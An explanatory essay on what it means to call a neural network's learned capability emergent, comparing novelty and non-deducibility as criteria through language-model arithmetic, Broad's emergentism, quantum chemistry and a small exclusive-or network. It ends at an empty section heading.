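# Emergent capabilities in neural networks: novelty and non-deducibility as criteria

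## What it means to call a learned capability emergent

In machine learning, an emergent capability is, roughly, something a neural network can do after training although nobody wrote it into the network. Philosophers and natural scientists were already using the word "emergent" for properties of a whole that its parts lack, or that nobody could have worked out from the parts. Researchers who study language models (neural networks that learn from large amounts of text) have borrowed the word in several conflicting senses, so the same capability can be emergent by one author's definition and not by another's.

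Arithmetic is a good test case. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sums of three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231, each after a single solved example. No sum needed a carry. The models got between 98.5% and 100% of the sums right. They had been trained only to predict the next piece of a text, with no extra training aimed at arithmetic or at following instructions.

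Models could do some of this years earlier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model scored 100% on two-digit additions and 80.2% on three-digit ones, this time with carries allowed. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, the GPT-3 team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions used in the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a gap in memorised answers.

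Nobody programmed addition into these models, and their training objective does not refer to it. Two criteria can be used to judge whether the ability is emergent. By the criterion of novelty, a property is emergent if nothing in a stated comparison class has it. For addition, that class could consist of the model's ingredients or simpler versions of the model. By the criterion of non-deducibility, a property is emergent if it cannot be deduced from a stated set of facts, called the deduction base. For addition, the question is whether somebody who knew enough about the text, the network and the training procedure could have deduced the ability beforehand.

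The puzzle now extends well beyond school arithmetic. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, contrasts the simplicity of next-word prediction with the fact that a system trained to continue text can overturn an eighty-year-old conjecture. But such systems also undergo much further training, which is one reason to start with a simple case like addition.

### Neurons, weights and training

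A neural network is a large mathematical function that engineers assemble from simple units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The weights w are the adjustable numbers, and a language model has billions of them. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layers of a language model receive a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or numbers. The last layer outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

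The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a language model it is the error in predicting the next token, usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the training text contains "214 + 352 = 566". A model that gives "566" a probability of 0.02 at that point has an error of about 3.9, and one that gives it 0.5 has an error of about 0.7. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the error down. For each weight, the computer works out how the error L would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

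w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step across a corpus that may contain trillions of words, applying the same rule whether the next token belongs to a recipe or a sum. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, the objective and the data, but nobody sets the weights by hand.

A network's weights start as random numbers, and the training text arrives in random order. The random seed is the number that determines both, so training again with a different seed produces a different network even if everything else stays the same. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of openly published models, whether a model of a given size acquires a capability can depend on the seed.

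Training on raw text, or pre-training, produces a base model. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a base model can continue a text plausibly but is unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. Developers turn it into a usable chatbot by post-training. They train it on sample requests with good responses, then on people's rankings of its answers, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Post-training may well include arithmetic, so a chatbot's correct addition is weak evidence of what prediction alone can produce. Baeumel and colleagues tested base models for that reason.

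Learning to predict text can help a model learn arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained from scratch only on addition were less accurate than models first pre-trained on text.

### Capabilities and single outputs

From here on, a capability is a task that a model can perform reliably under stated conditions. One correct sum is weak evidence of a capability, because a machine that printed a random number between 100 and 999 would get a three-digit answer right about once in 900 attempts.

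GPT-3's accuracy on four-digit addition depended on how many solved examples came before the question. It scored 4% with none, 14% with one and 25.5% with several. There is therefore no single answer to whether GPT-3 "can" add four-digit numbers, though it doesn't seem reliable under any of these conditions.

Test scores can mislead in the other direction too. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, treat a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across many similar test items, and one of their examples shows how a score differs from that. After a round of further pre-training, their model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell to 25.14. The model's answers showed that it often gave the correct one and then kept writing, because an error in the training set-up had switched off the signal that teaches a model where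 to stop. When they restored that signal and left the training data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model had lost some of its ability to reason and that the ability had later emerged again.

*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a book on the theory of deep learning, defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified observable, and treats any such statement as a hypothesis to test. On that view, calling GPT-3's addition emergent does not explain anything about it.

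### What machine-learning researchers mean by "emergent"

In *Position*, a critique of common claims about large language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found at least four senses of "emergent properties" in the research literature.

The most influential definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They count an ability as emergent when it is "present in larger models" but missing from smaller ones. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their definition, but adds the word "suddenly" and cautions that the suddenness is disputed.

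Taken alone, the definition is purely a novelty criterion, with smaller models as the comparison class. But Wei and colleagues infer from it that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. That is a claim of non-deducibility, with the smaller models' results as the deduction base, and it doesn't follow, because a skill that no small model has may still appear exactly where extrapolation predicted. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the formal definition leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues' paper relies on both. Read literally, the definition also covers abilities that develop gradually, just as professional basketball players can do things they could not do at the age of five.

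"Present" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Wei and colleagues require only performance well above chance, and chance is close to zero on an open-ended sum. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters (weights). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that this model scored below 10% on those tasks, so it did not yet have the capability if having one requires reliability.

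Some researchers define emergence as a sharp, unforeseen jump in ability. Rogers and Luccioni take this definition from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who describe it in order to argue that the sharpness comes from how researchers score the answers. Sharpness describes the shape of a curve and falls under neither criterion, since both sharp and gradual improvements can be foreseen or unforeseen. Unpredictability does fall under non-deducibility, once someone specifies who is predicting and from what information.

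A third use applies the word to whatever a model can do without explicit training for it. This is the sense that fits the opening example best, and it is also the slipperiest. Rogers and Luccioni split it in two:

- On one reading, the model never met training data for the task. That is novelty, with the training data as the comparison class. They know of no evidence that any language model has an emergent property in this sense, because nobody has a method for tracing how much support a given output had in the training text, beyond searching for near-exact matches. The GPT-3 team's search was of that kind. It counts against rote recall of those particular sums, but it would have missed an arithmetic textbook with different ones.
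- On the other reading, the data was there and the developers were unaware of it. Rogers and Luccioni remark that training a language model then becomes a very expensive way to find out what is on the Web. A model that produces plausible chess moves has, after all, had plenty of published games to learn from. This reading is closer to non-deducibility, but the deduction base is only what the developers happened to know. Somebody who had read the corpus might not have been surprised at all.

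A task could also be called untrained if the training objective does not specify it. Next-token prediction specifies no task except itself, so every other capability of a base model would count as untrained. Millière and Buckner come close to this reading when they discuss capacities that arise as by-products of text prediction. They add that researchers can often trace such capacities back to the training data afterwards. That is a fair objection to calling the capacities novel relative to the data, but it leaves open whether anyone could have deduced them in advance.

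In the fourth use, which is nearly the reverse of the third, an emergent property is one that the model learned from its pre-training data. Rogers and Luccioni prefer to call these "learned properties". In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) attribute a similar usage to the media, which call everything that develops implicitly during pre-training "emergent". CSET holds that every ability of a neural network is emergent, since people design only its structure and training procedure. If this use sets a criterion at all, it is novelty relative to the untrained network with random weights, and all successful learning meets it.

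Berti and colleagues also record an older sense of emergence, from the study of complex systems. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described computational abilities that arise collectively in networks of simple, equivalent neurons. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction (2026)* argues for a return to that sense, in which many components following local rules produce order across the whole. This is also a novelty criterion, with the single neuron as the point of comparison. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whom the survey quotes, propose a mixed criterion that requires the system to have a few coarse-grained variables that predict its behaviour without the details of weights and activations.

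Berti and colleagues think that the definitions differ less over what emergence is than over where to look for it. That may be true of the definitions they list, but the disagreement across the field is deeper, since one author requires that the skill be absent from the data and another requires that the data supply it. Rogers (2025) presented a survey of 220 language-technology researchers and doctoral students in the lecture *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*. Most of them took "emergence" to mean something like generalisation, and most did not believe in it. Few researchers would deny that language models generalise to some extent, so some respondents were probably rejecting a different meaning from the one they had given.

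### Dependence and autonomy

Philosophers use a more general notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, something emergent depends on some base and is also autonomous from it. A tornado, the entry's example, could not exist without the dust and debris that compose it, but no particular speck is essential, and a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. The entry largely sets human artifacts aside, so applying this notion to neural networks requires a separate argument.

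Of the two conditions for emergence, dependence and autonomy, dependence is easy to establish. Philosophers often define it as supervenience, which means that the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts differ. Two copies of a language model with identical weights, running the same code on the same prompts with the same random numbers, cannot differ in whether they add correctly. The converse fails, because two networks with quite different weights may both add correctly. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and many take it as one sign of autonomy.

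Weak and strong emergence differ in how much autonomy the whole has from its parts. In weak emergence, the parts and their laws can still fix everything about the whole. The philosopher Mark Bedau defines weak emergence more narrowly, requiring that the property be derivable only by simulating the system step by step. In strong emergence, the whole has powers or laws that the parts and their laws do not fix. CSET dismisses strong emergence for deep learning in a footnote.

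Emergence can also be classified as epistemic or ontological. A capability is epistemically emergent for an observer who cannot predict or explain it, whereas ontological emergence belongs to the system itself and does not depend on what anyone knows. The encyclopedia entry treats both weak and strong emergence as ontological, so "weak" does not mean "merely epistemic". If a model's ability to add surprised its developers, it was epistemically emergent for them, but a closer look at the training text might have ended that without any change to the model's weights.

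Rogers and Luccioni conflate epistemic emergence with emergence in the world itself when they turn to philosophy. They accept that large language models are emergent in the philosophers' sense because nobody can yet explain from the weights what information a model encodes. They say the same of a small network that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, so large models are not special in this respect. But this reason depends on the current state of research, and better research could remove it, so the emergence is epistemic. The philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar move in 1925, when he used deducibility as a test for a kind of autonomy that he located in the world itself.

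## Non-deducibility as the mark of emergence

Whether somebody can deduce a property depends on what they start from and how they may reason. The criterion of non-deducibility therefore has three places to fill. A property P of a system S is emergent relative to a deduction base B if "S has P" does not follow from B by the permitted means of inference, M:

P is emergent in S, relative to B and M, if and only if B ⊬ P(S) by M

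The sign ⊬ stands for "does not yield". Until somebody specifies P, B and M, the claim is neither true nor false.

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives a simple example with batteries. Two 1.5-volt batteries supply 3 volts when joined end to end and facing the same way, but only 1.5 volts when joined side by side. The separate voltages don't determine the total, so a total of 3 volts is emergent relative to a base containing only those voltages. If the wiring diagram is added to the base, the total can be deduced, provided that either M or the base includes the rule that voltages in series add up. The choice of P also matters, because "at most 3 volts" follows from the separate voltages and the rules for circuits without the diagram.

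Adding premises never invalidates a deduction, so a larger base can remove emergence but cannot create it. A base that is too rich removes emergence entirely. Hempel and Oppenheim credit the philosopher Kurt Grelling with observing that hydrogen's properties include that of forming, with oxygen, a compound that is liquid at room temperature. If the base includes that property, we can deduce that water is liquid, and if it includes all such properties of parts, no whole has any emergent properties. With an empty base, every fact that logic alone does not settle is emergent. Much of the philosophical argument has been about which base between these extremes to use.

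### The mathematical archangel

In the 1920s biologists argued about whether life needs anything beyond physics and chemistry. Mechanists held that a living body's behaviour can be deduced from the laws that its materials obey elsewhere. Some of their opponents, the vitalists, believed that living things alone contain an extra component, the "entelechy". Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, described a third position, in which living things have no extra component but their behaviour still cannot be deduced from those laws.

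On this view, the characteristic properties of a whole are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its constituents in isolation and in other kinds of whole. The base for the deduction also includes the proportions and arrangement of the constituents in this whole, but it excludes any observation of wholes of this kind, and that exclusion blocks Grelling's trick. Broad saw the difficulty too. A chemist may count "forms silver chloride with chlorine" among the properties of silver, but then nobody knows all the properties of silver until they have observed how it reacts with chlorine.

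The means of inference need as much care as the base. Every deduction about a whole relies on some law of composition, which people have learned from other wholes and often forget they are using. If one tap alone delivers 3 litres a minute and another 5, it does not follow logically that together they deliver 8. They may share a pipe, or one may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when the water mixes. Velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles combine to make 5, and people know that rule only from experience.

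The laws of composition for clocks are general, so someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will run from its construction and from how springs and wheels behave elsewhere. Broad thought that chemistry was probably different. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the law connecting the properties of silver chloride with those of silver and chlorine was neither a special case of a law for all compounds nor a combination of one law about silver compounds and another about chlorine compounds. Chemists could discover it only by studying silver chloride. Broad called irreducible laws that connect one level of organisation with the next "trans-ordinal" laws.

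Broad nevertheless held that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, since the same properties appear whenever the two elements combine in the right way. This is compatible with non-deducibility because the constituents fix the result given the trans-ordinal law, but nobody can deduce the law itself. The distinction answers early critics of emergence, who complained that nothing could both depend on its base and be autonomous from it.

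The words "even in theory" exclude failures of deduction caused by human limits. Broad imagines a "mathematical archangel" that makes no errors in calculation and sees atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce from the structure of atoms that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia and that ammonia dissolves readily in water. If chemistry is emergent, it has to observe a sample to learn these things. In neither case could it deduce the smell of ammonia. It could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves, but not that a smell would accompany them.

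### Emergence relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim kept deducibility as the criterion and stated its hidden parameters. They define a characteristic W of an object w as emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if W does not follow, given T, from a description of the Pt-parts of w that covers every attribute in G. In the three-place schema, Pt and G specify the base, and T is part of the means.

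Each parameter can change whether a property counts as emergent. The volume of a brick wall can be deduced by adding the volumes of its bricks, but not by adding the volumes of its molecules. A form of lactic acid found in muscle rotates the plane of polarised light, and no one can predict this from the chemical characteristics of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen alone. A chemist can predict it from the fact that the molecule contains a carbon atom attached to four different atoms or groups, but only by using a theory that such an atom makes a solution rotate the light. Even deducing the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms requires a law of addition, which relativity has shown to be slightly inaccurate.

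Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence is not "an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena" but a sign of how much people know at a given time, so a property may stop being emergent as knowledge grows. One of their examples counts against Broad, who had called it useless to compare compounds in the hope of finding a general law that would predict their properties. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the regularities among the known elements to predict the existence of germanium, along with various properties of the element and of several of its compounds. Chemists discovered germanium in 1886. Mendeleev's success shows that Broad was too pessimistic about comparing compounds, but not that every property of every compound follows from a general law. Broad had also granted that some general laws exist, such as the one by which a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound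 acidic.

The conclusion about ontology goes further than the definition supports. Scientific progress changes which theory people hold, but once T, Pt and G are fixed, whether W follows is a matter of logic that no discovery will change. If T is the chemistry of 1925, the claim of emergence concerns the state of knowledge in 1925. But T could also be the complete set of true fundamental laws, known or not, and then the claim is still relative to T but isn't about anyone's knowledge. Hempel and Oppenheim separately objected that claims of absolute unpredictability encourage researchers to give up.

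### When only the words are missing

A deduction can also fail because the conclusion contains a term that the premises lack. "Reproduction" is not a term of physics, so purely physical premises cannot, by logic alone, yield a statement that something reproduces. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that this would make life emergent for a trivial reason. They therefore added to T all known laws connecting physical and chemical terms with biological ones.

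Adding connecting laws to the theory may rule out too many cases of emergence. Suppose the only available connecting law is that bodies with a certain chemical structure reproduce, and nothing explains why. With this law in the theory, we can deduce that such bodies reproduce, but the law is exactly what an emergentist means by a trans-ordinal law. *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (McLaughlin, 1992) raises this point against Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who in 1961 allowed such "bridge laws" in reducing one theory to another. Critics in the following years objected that a theory has not been reduced if the bridge laws remain unexplained.

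Identities, by contrast, need no further explanation. Chemists needed evidence to establish that water is H₂O, but once they had it, they didn't have to explain why water always accompanies H₂O, since the two are the same substance. McLaughlin argues that Broad would have allowed identities like this into the base, along with identities between properties. So when a deduction fails for lack of vocabulary, the failure is verbal if a definition or an identity is enough to repair it, but the property is emergent in Broad's sense if the repair requires a law that nothing else explains.

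### Unexpected, or not deducible even in principle

People also call things emergent simply because they did not expect them. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce those truths, even in principle, from the truths of the lower level. This use of "weak" is looser than Bedau's, which depends on what a derivation would require rather than on whether the result is surprising.

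The Game of Life has many examples of emergence that is unexpected but deducible. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all change together by a fixed rule. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live squares, the glider, regains its shape after four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Few people would guess from reading the rule that it produces travelling shapes, but anyone with squared paper can deduce the glider's movement from the rule and the starting pattern. The glider's emergence is therefore epistemic, because it depends on what an observer foresees.

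Chalmers's *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006) qualifies the strong definition by requiring that the phenomenon arise from the lower-level domain. Without this requirement, rainfall in Peru would be strongly emergent relative to atoms in Norway, since it cannot be deduced from them.

The phrase "truths of the lower level" can also mean either the lower-level laws together with the initial conditions, or all the lower-level facts at every place and time. Chalmers, following Laplace, imagines a being of unlimited intellect and asks what it could deduce from each. Given the full distribution of atoms through space and time, it could plausibly work out the distribution of molecules, even if it could not derive the laws of molecules from the laws of atoms.

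This separates the two chemical examples that Broad had put side by side. Suppose that silver chloride obeyed a law of its own. A being that knew only the initial conditions and the laws that particles obey elsewhere could not predict what the compound does in water, but a being with the complete record of every particle's position could read it from the record. The behaviour of silver chloride would be emergent relative to the first base but not the second. Chalmers treats this as an intermediate kind of emergence, but it is still radical, because the ordinary laws of particles would not fully govern how particles move. The smell of ammonia is a harder case because, if Chalmers is right about conscious experience, it could not be deduced even from the complete record.

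### What quantum mechanics did to the chemical example

McLaughlin gives the best-known account of how the chemical case for emergence collapsed. He uses the name "British Emergentism" for a tradition that began with John Stuart Mill in 1843 and produced its last major work, the book containing the chapter on mechanism, in 1925. The doctrine implies that certain arrangements of particles exert fundamental forces that no pair of particles exerts, which McLaughlin calls configurational forces. Two elementary particles cannot exert the van der Waals forces found between molecules either, but these forces don't count as configurational because they come from electromagnetism and so are not fundamental.

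Schrödinger's equation, published in 1926, shows where a configurational force would have to go:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ

Here ψ describes the state of a system, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. A hydrogen molecule has two protons and two electrons, which make six pairs. To a good approximation, its Hamiltonian contains the kinetic energy of each particle and the electrical energy of each pair:

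H = Σᵢ (kinetic energy of particle i) + Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢqⱼ / (4πε₀rᵢⱼ)

The q's are electric charges, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two particles and ε₀ is another constant. The equation does not determine what belongs in H. An emergentist could add a term that is zero everywhere except inside hydrogen molecules, which is why McLaughlin holds that quantum mechanics is logically compatible with emergentism. But chemists have found no need for such a term. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London derived, approximately, how two hydrogen atoms bond, using only the electrical terms and the general rules of quantum mechanics. Everything they used could be known without studying hydrogen molecules, as the emergentist's criterion requires.

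The mechanists were also wrong to expect that they could explain bonding by adding up the properties of individual electrons, and McLaughlin credits Broad with seeing that this would fail. In quantum mechanics, the joint state of two electrons generally cannot be split into a separate state for each. The law of composition turned out to be general, as the mechanists had hoped, but not additive.

The remaining difficulty for most of chemistry was practical. Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who declared in 1929 that the physical laws behind the whole of chemistry were known, but thought the equations were far too complicated to solve. That complexity would not be an obstacle for the archangel.

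Dirac may have been too hasty about molecular structure. Acetone and propionaldehyde have different structures but contain the same atoms (three of carbon, six of hydrogen and one of oxygen), so they have the same Hamiltonian, H. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes this as a long-standing problem in the philosophy of chemistry, because it means that nobody can strictly derive a molecule's structure from quantum mechanics. In practice, chemists usually fix the positions of the nuclei first and then solve for the electrons, but critics reply that this assumes the structure the theory was supposed to explain. How much this matters for emergence depends on what the base includes. Broad included the arrangement of the constituents, so the problem doesn't support his kind of chemical emergence. If the base is only a list of particles and the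 laws they obey, the structure of acetone could still be emergent.

Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute the history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, arguing that philosophical criticism, especially from the logical empiricists, ended the movement and that many contemporaries thought quantum theory supported emergentism. In 1926 the entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that science was coming to recognise emergence, and Niels Bohr held that biology must take life as an elementary fact beyond explanation. Hilbert and Sartenaer searched the literature of the period and found nobody who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. This is good evidence about why people stopped believing in emergence, but it has little bearing on whether chemical bonds are emergent, and they explicitly leave that part of McLaughlin's case alone.

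One of the old criticisms they endorse also misreads Broad. It objects that there is no reason why people should know the laws of motion without experience and the laws of chemistry only through it. But Broad had said that the rule by which forces combine can be learned only by experiment. He was contrasting laws that hold for wholes of every kind with laws that hold for only one kind.

### From a failed deduction to a further law

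Broad inferred that if a property cannot be deduced from the base facts even in principle, the world contains an additional, irreducible law. This inference needs the further premise that a perfect reasoner could deduce from the base facts any property they fix by themselves.

The usual objection to that premise is that deduction relates descriptions, whereas fixing relates facts. "The glass contains water" does not follow by logic alone from "the glass contains H₂O", yet no glass could contain one without the other. The deduction fails because we have two words for one substance. In her book *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), Jessica Wilson objects on similar grounds to defining strong emergence by failures of deduction. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, she thinks such failures are not distinctive of strong emergence, because they also occur where the dependence is of a kind that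 any physicalist can accept. She argues that strong emergence should have a metaphysical definition, even if some failure of knowledge always accompanies it. Wilson (2024), *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes weak from strong emergence by whether it is compatible with physicalism.

McLaughlin defends the emergentists by reading Broad as allowing every necessary truth to serve as an unstated premise, including those that people discover only by experiment. "Water is H₂O" is one of these, so the deduction about the glass succeeds. But on this reading, "P is deducible from B" means no more than "B could not hold without P". The inference from non-deducibility to metaphysics is then safe because the two claims are the same, and nobody can apply the test without already knowing which identities hold. People can apply the test with a stricter notion of deduction, but it then counts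 some properties as emergent when they are not.

A more modest position is to treat failure of deduction in principle as evidence that the base does not determine the property. Chalmers, for example, writes that such a failure "suggests" that new fundamental laws are needed. The strength of the evidence depends on how the failure was established. Trying and failing to deduce the property is not enough, since somebody cleverer might succeed. A better method is to find two cases that agree on everything in the base but differ in the property. The two ways of wiring a pair of batteries are such cases when the base is the separate voltages, and acetone and propionaldehyde are when the base is a list of atoms. Both pairs actually exist, which proves that these bases do not determine the property.

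The argument that consciousness is strongly emergent has the same form, but one of the two cases it compares is imaginary. Chalmers argues that it seems coherent to suppose a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. It also seems that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers still holds that duplicating a brain state in the actual world would duplicate the experience, but by a law of nature that physics does not contain. In philosophers' terms, consciousness supervenes on the physical with nomological necessity, which depends on the actual laws of nature, but not with metaphysical necessity, which would hold whatever the laws were. A critic can grant that the imagined world is coherent but deny that it is possible, as someone ignorant of chemistry might coherently imagine H₂O without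 water.

The chemical emergentists never had a persuasive pair of either kind. Their own view ruled out a real one, because it held that all samples with the same constituents in the same arrangement behave alike. Their evidence was that chemists, who did not yet have quantum mechanics, had tried to derive the properties of compounds and failed. This was a failure in practice, and Broad was careful to add "so far as we know".

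## Novelty as the mark of emergence

To show that a property is novel, nobody has to attempt a deduction, because a comparison is enough. Let C be the comparison class:

P is novel in S, relative to C, if and only if S has P and nothing in C has P

Novelty depends on the choice of C much as non-deducibility depends on the choice of base. Adding members to C can remove novelty but never create it. If C is empty, every property of S is novel, and if C contains a perfect copy of S, almost none are. A claim of novelty is therefore incomplete unless it states the class. In *4. Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, an essay on networks that recognise images, the philosopher Paul Humphreys makes the general point that an emergent feature has to emerge from something else.

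Scientists often use the parts of S as C, as the physicist Ross McKenzie does in *Emergence*, a review of emergence across the sciences. A piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. Diamond is hard and graphite is soft, although both consist of carbon atoms. For a neural network, the parts are only one of several reasonable choices for C.

### What a capability can be new relative to

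Consider the capability of reading a written addition of two three-digit numbers and reliably producing the right answer. The base models that Baeumel and colleagues tested have it, at least for sums without carrying. Whether it is new depends on the class:

- No single neuron in a language model reads a question and writes an answer, so the capability is new relative to single neurons. But the wording matters. A neuron with two inputs, both weights set to 1 and an f that leaves the sum unchanged, adds any two numbers it receives. What no neuron does alone is handle addition as text.
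- An untrained network of the same size almost never gets a sum right, so the capability is new relative to it.
- Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. The capability is new relative to the earliest checkpoints, but almost certainly not relative to one saved a few steps before the end.
- The capability is new relative to the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights, which could not add three-digit numbers reliably. A small model with better training data might do well, so the class has to specify which smaller models it contains.
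- A body of text cannot perform a task, so a comparison with the training data needs a different question. Somebody might ask whether the text contains the answers, or whether it contains demonstrations of the method. The capability could be new in the first sense and not in the second.
- Relative to earlier machines, addition is not new at all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes calculators as capable because engineers built many efficient procedures for arithmetic into them.

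People who disagree about whether a model's arithmetic is "really new" may therefore agree on every fact and have different classes in mind.

Philosophers call a comparison between a system and its parts synchronic, because it concerns one moment, and a comparison with the system's earlier stages diachronic. Diachronic comparisons depend on history, so copying a trained network's weights to a new computer produces a network that can do whatever the original can but has no earlier checkpoints of its own to differ from. Humphreys's chapter *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence* makes a similar point about Bedau's weak emergence, which one of two indistinguishable states can have and the other lack.

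### A function that no single unit computes

A network of three units is small enough to check both criteria completely. Its task is the exclusive-or function, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way. The network consists of threshold units, which are neurons that output 1 (they "fire") if their weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold and output 0 otherwise:

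h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5

h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

the output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₁ detects that at least one input is on, and h₂ detects that both are. The output unit fires when h₁ does and h₂ does not, which is exclusive-or.

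No single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire when only the first input is 1, so w₁ > t, and when only the second is, so w₂ > t. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are 1, which contradicts exclusive-or.

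Computing exclusive-or is novel relative to single threshold units, and it is also deducible if the base contains the weights, the thresholds and the wiring. The table above shows the deduction, which uses only arithmetic.

XOR is no longer new if the class includes other kinds of neuron. A single neuron with weights 1 and −1 and an activation function f that squares its input computes (x₁ − x₂)², which matches XOR on the four inputs (0, 1, 1 and 0). "New relative to single neurons" is therefore too vague even here, because whether XOR is new depends on f.

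### Butterfield on deducing something new

The exclusive-or network looks like a counterexample to a common assumption. Many writers suppose that if behaviour is really new, nobody can deduce it from a theory of the parts. Butterfield, in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, rejects this. Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, takes emergence to be behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class. "Robust" means, roughly, that the behaviour stays the same under different choices of the class or different assumptions about it. Reduction, on the same account, is deduction with the help of definitions:

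T_b together with D implies T_t

T_b is the more basic theory, T_t describes the whole, and the definitions D translate the terms of T_t into those of T_b. For the small network, T_b gives the rule for each unit, T_t is the statement that the output is the exclusive-or of the inputs, and D defines exclusive-or. The behaviour is also fairly robust, since the threshold of h₁ can range from 0 up to but not including 1, and that of h₂ from 1 up to but not including 2, without changing any of the network's outputs.

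Butterfield admits that the account leaves room for disagreement about which class is appropriate, what counts as a striking difference, and how much variation a behaviour must survive to be robust. It also seems paradoxical that the conclusion of a valid deduction could be new, since the deduction adds no content to its premises. In the network's case, the deduction adds nothing to the rules for all three units together, but its conclusion can still be new because novelty compares the network with threshold units taken one at a time.

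For examples from physics and mathematics, Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, appeals to limits. One of them is a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré analysed. Suppose the wheel has N red and N black sectors of equal size, in alternation, and that the croupier's way of spinning makes some stopping points likelier than others. Measure the stopping point x from 0 to 1 around the wheel, and let the probability density be 2x, so that the ball favours the end of the circuit. If each pair of sectors begins with red, adding up the red areas gives:

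probability of red = 1/2 − 1/(4N)

With one pair of sectors the probability is 0.25. With 18 pairs it is about 0.486, and as N goes to infinity it approaches a limit of exactly one half. Every other probability density gives the same limit. No wheel with finitely many sectors makes red and black exactly equally likely for every way the croupier might spin it, yet this property of the limit follows by calculation.

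Butterfield denies that infinite limits, such as a roulette wheel with infinitely many sectors, are physically real. Real wheels show a weaker form of the behaviour, because with many narrow sectors red and black are nearly equally likely for a wide range of spinning habits. Butterfield also counts this as emergence, in a weaker sense of "novel and robust". The exclusive-or network needs no limit in either sense, which fits his view that emergence does not always involve one.

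### The criteria are independent

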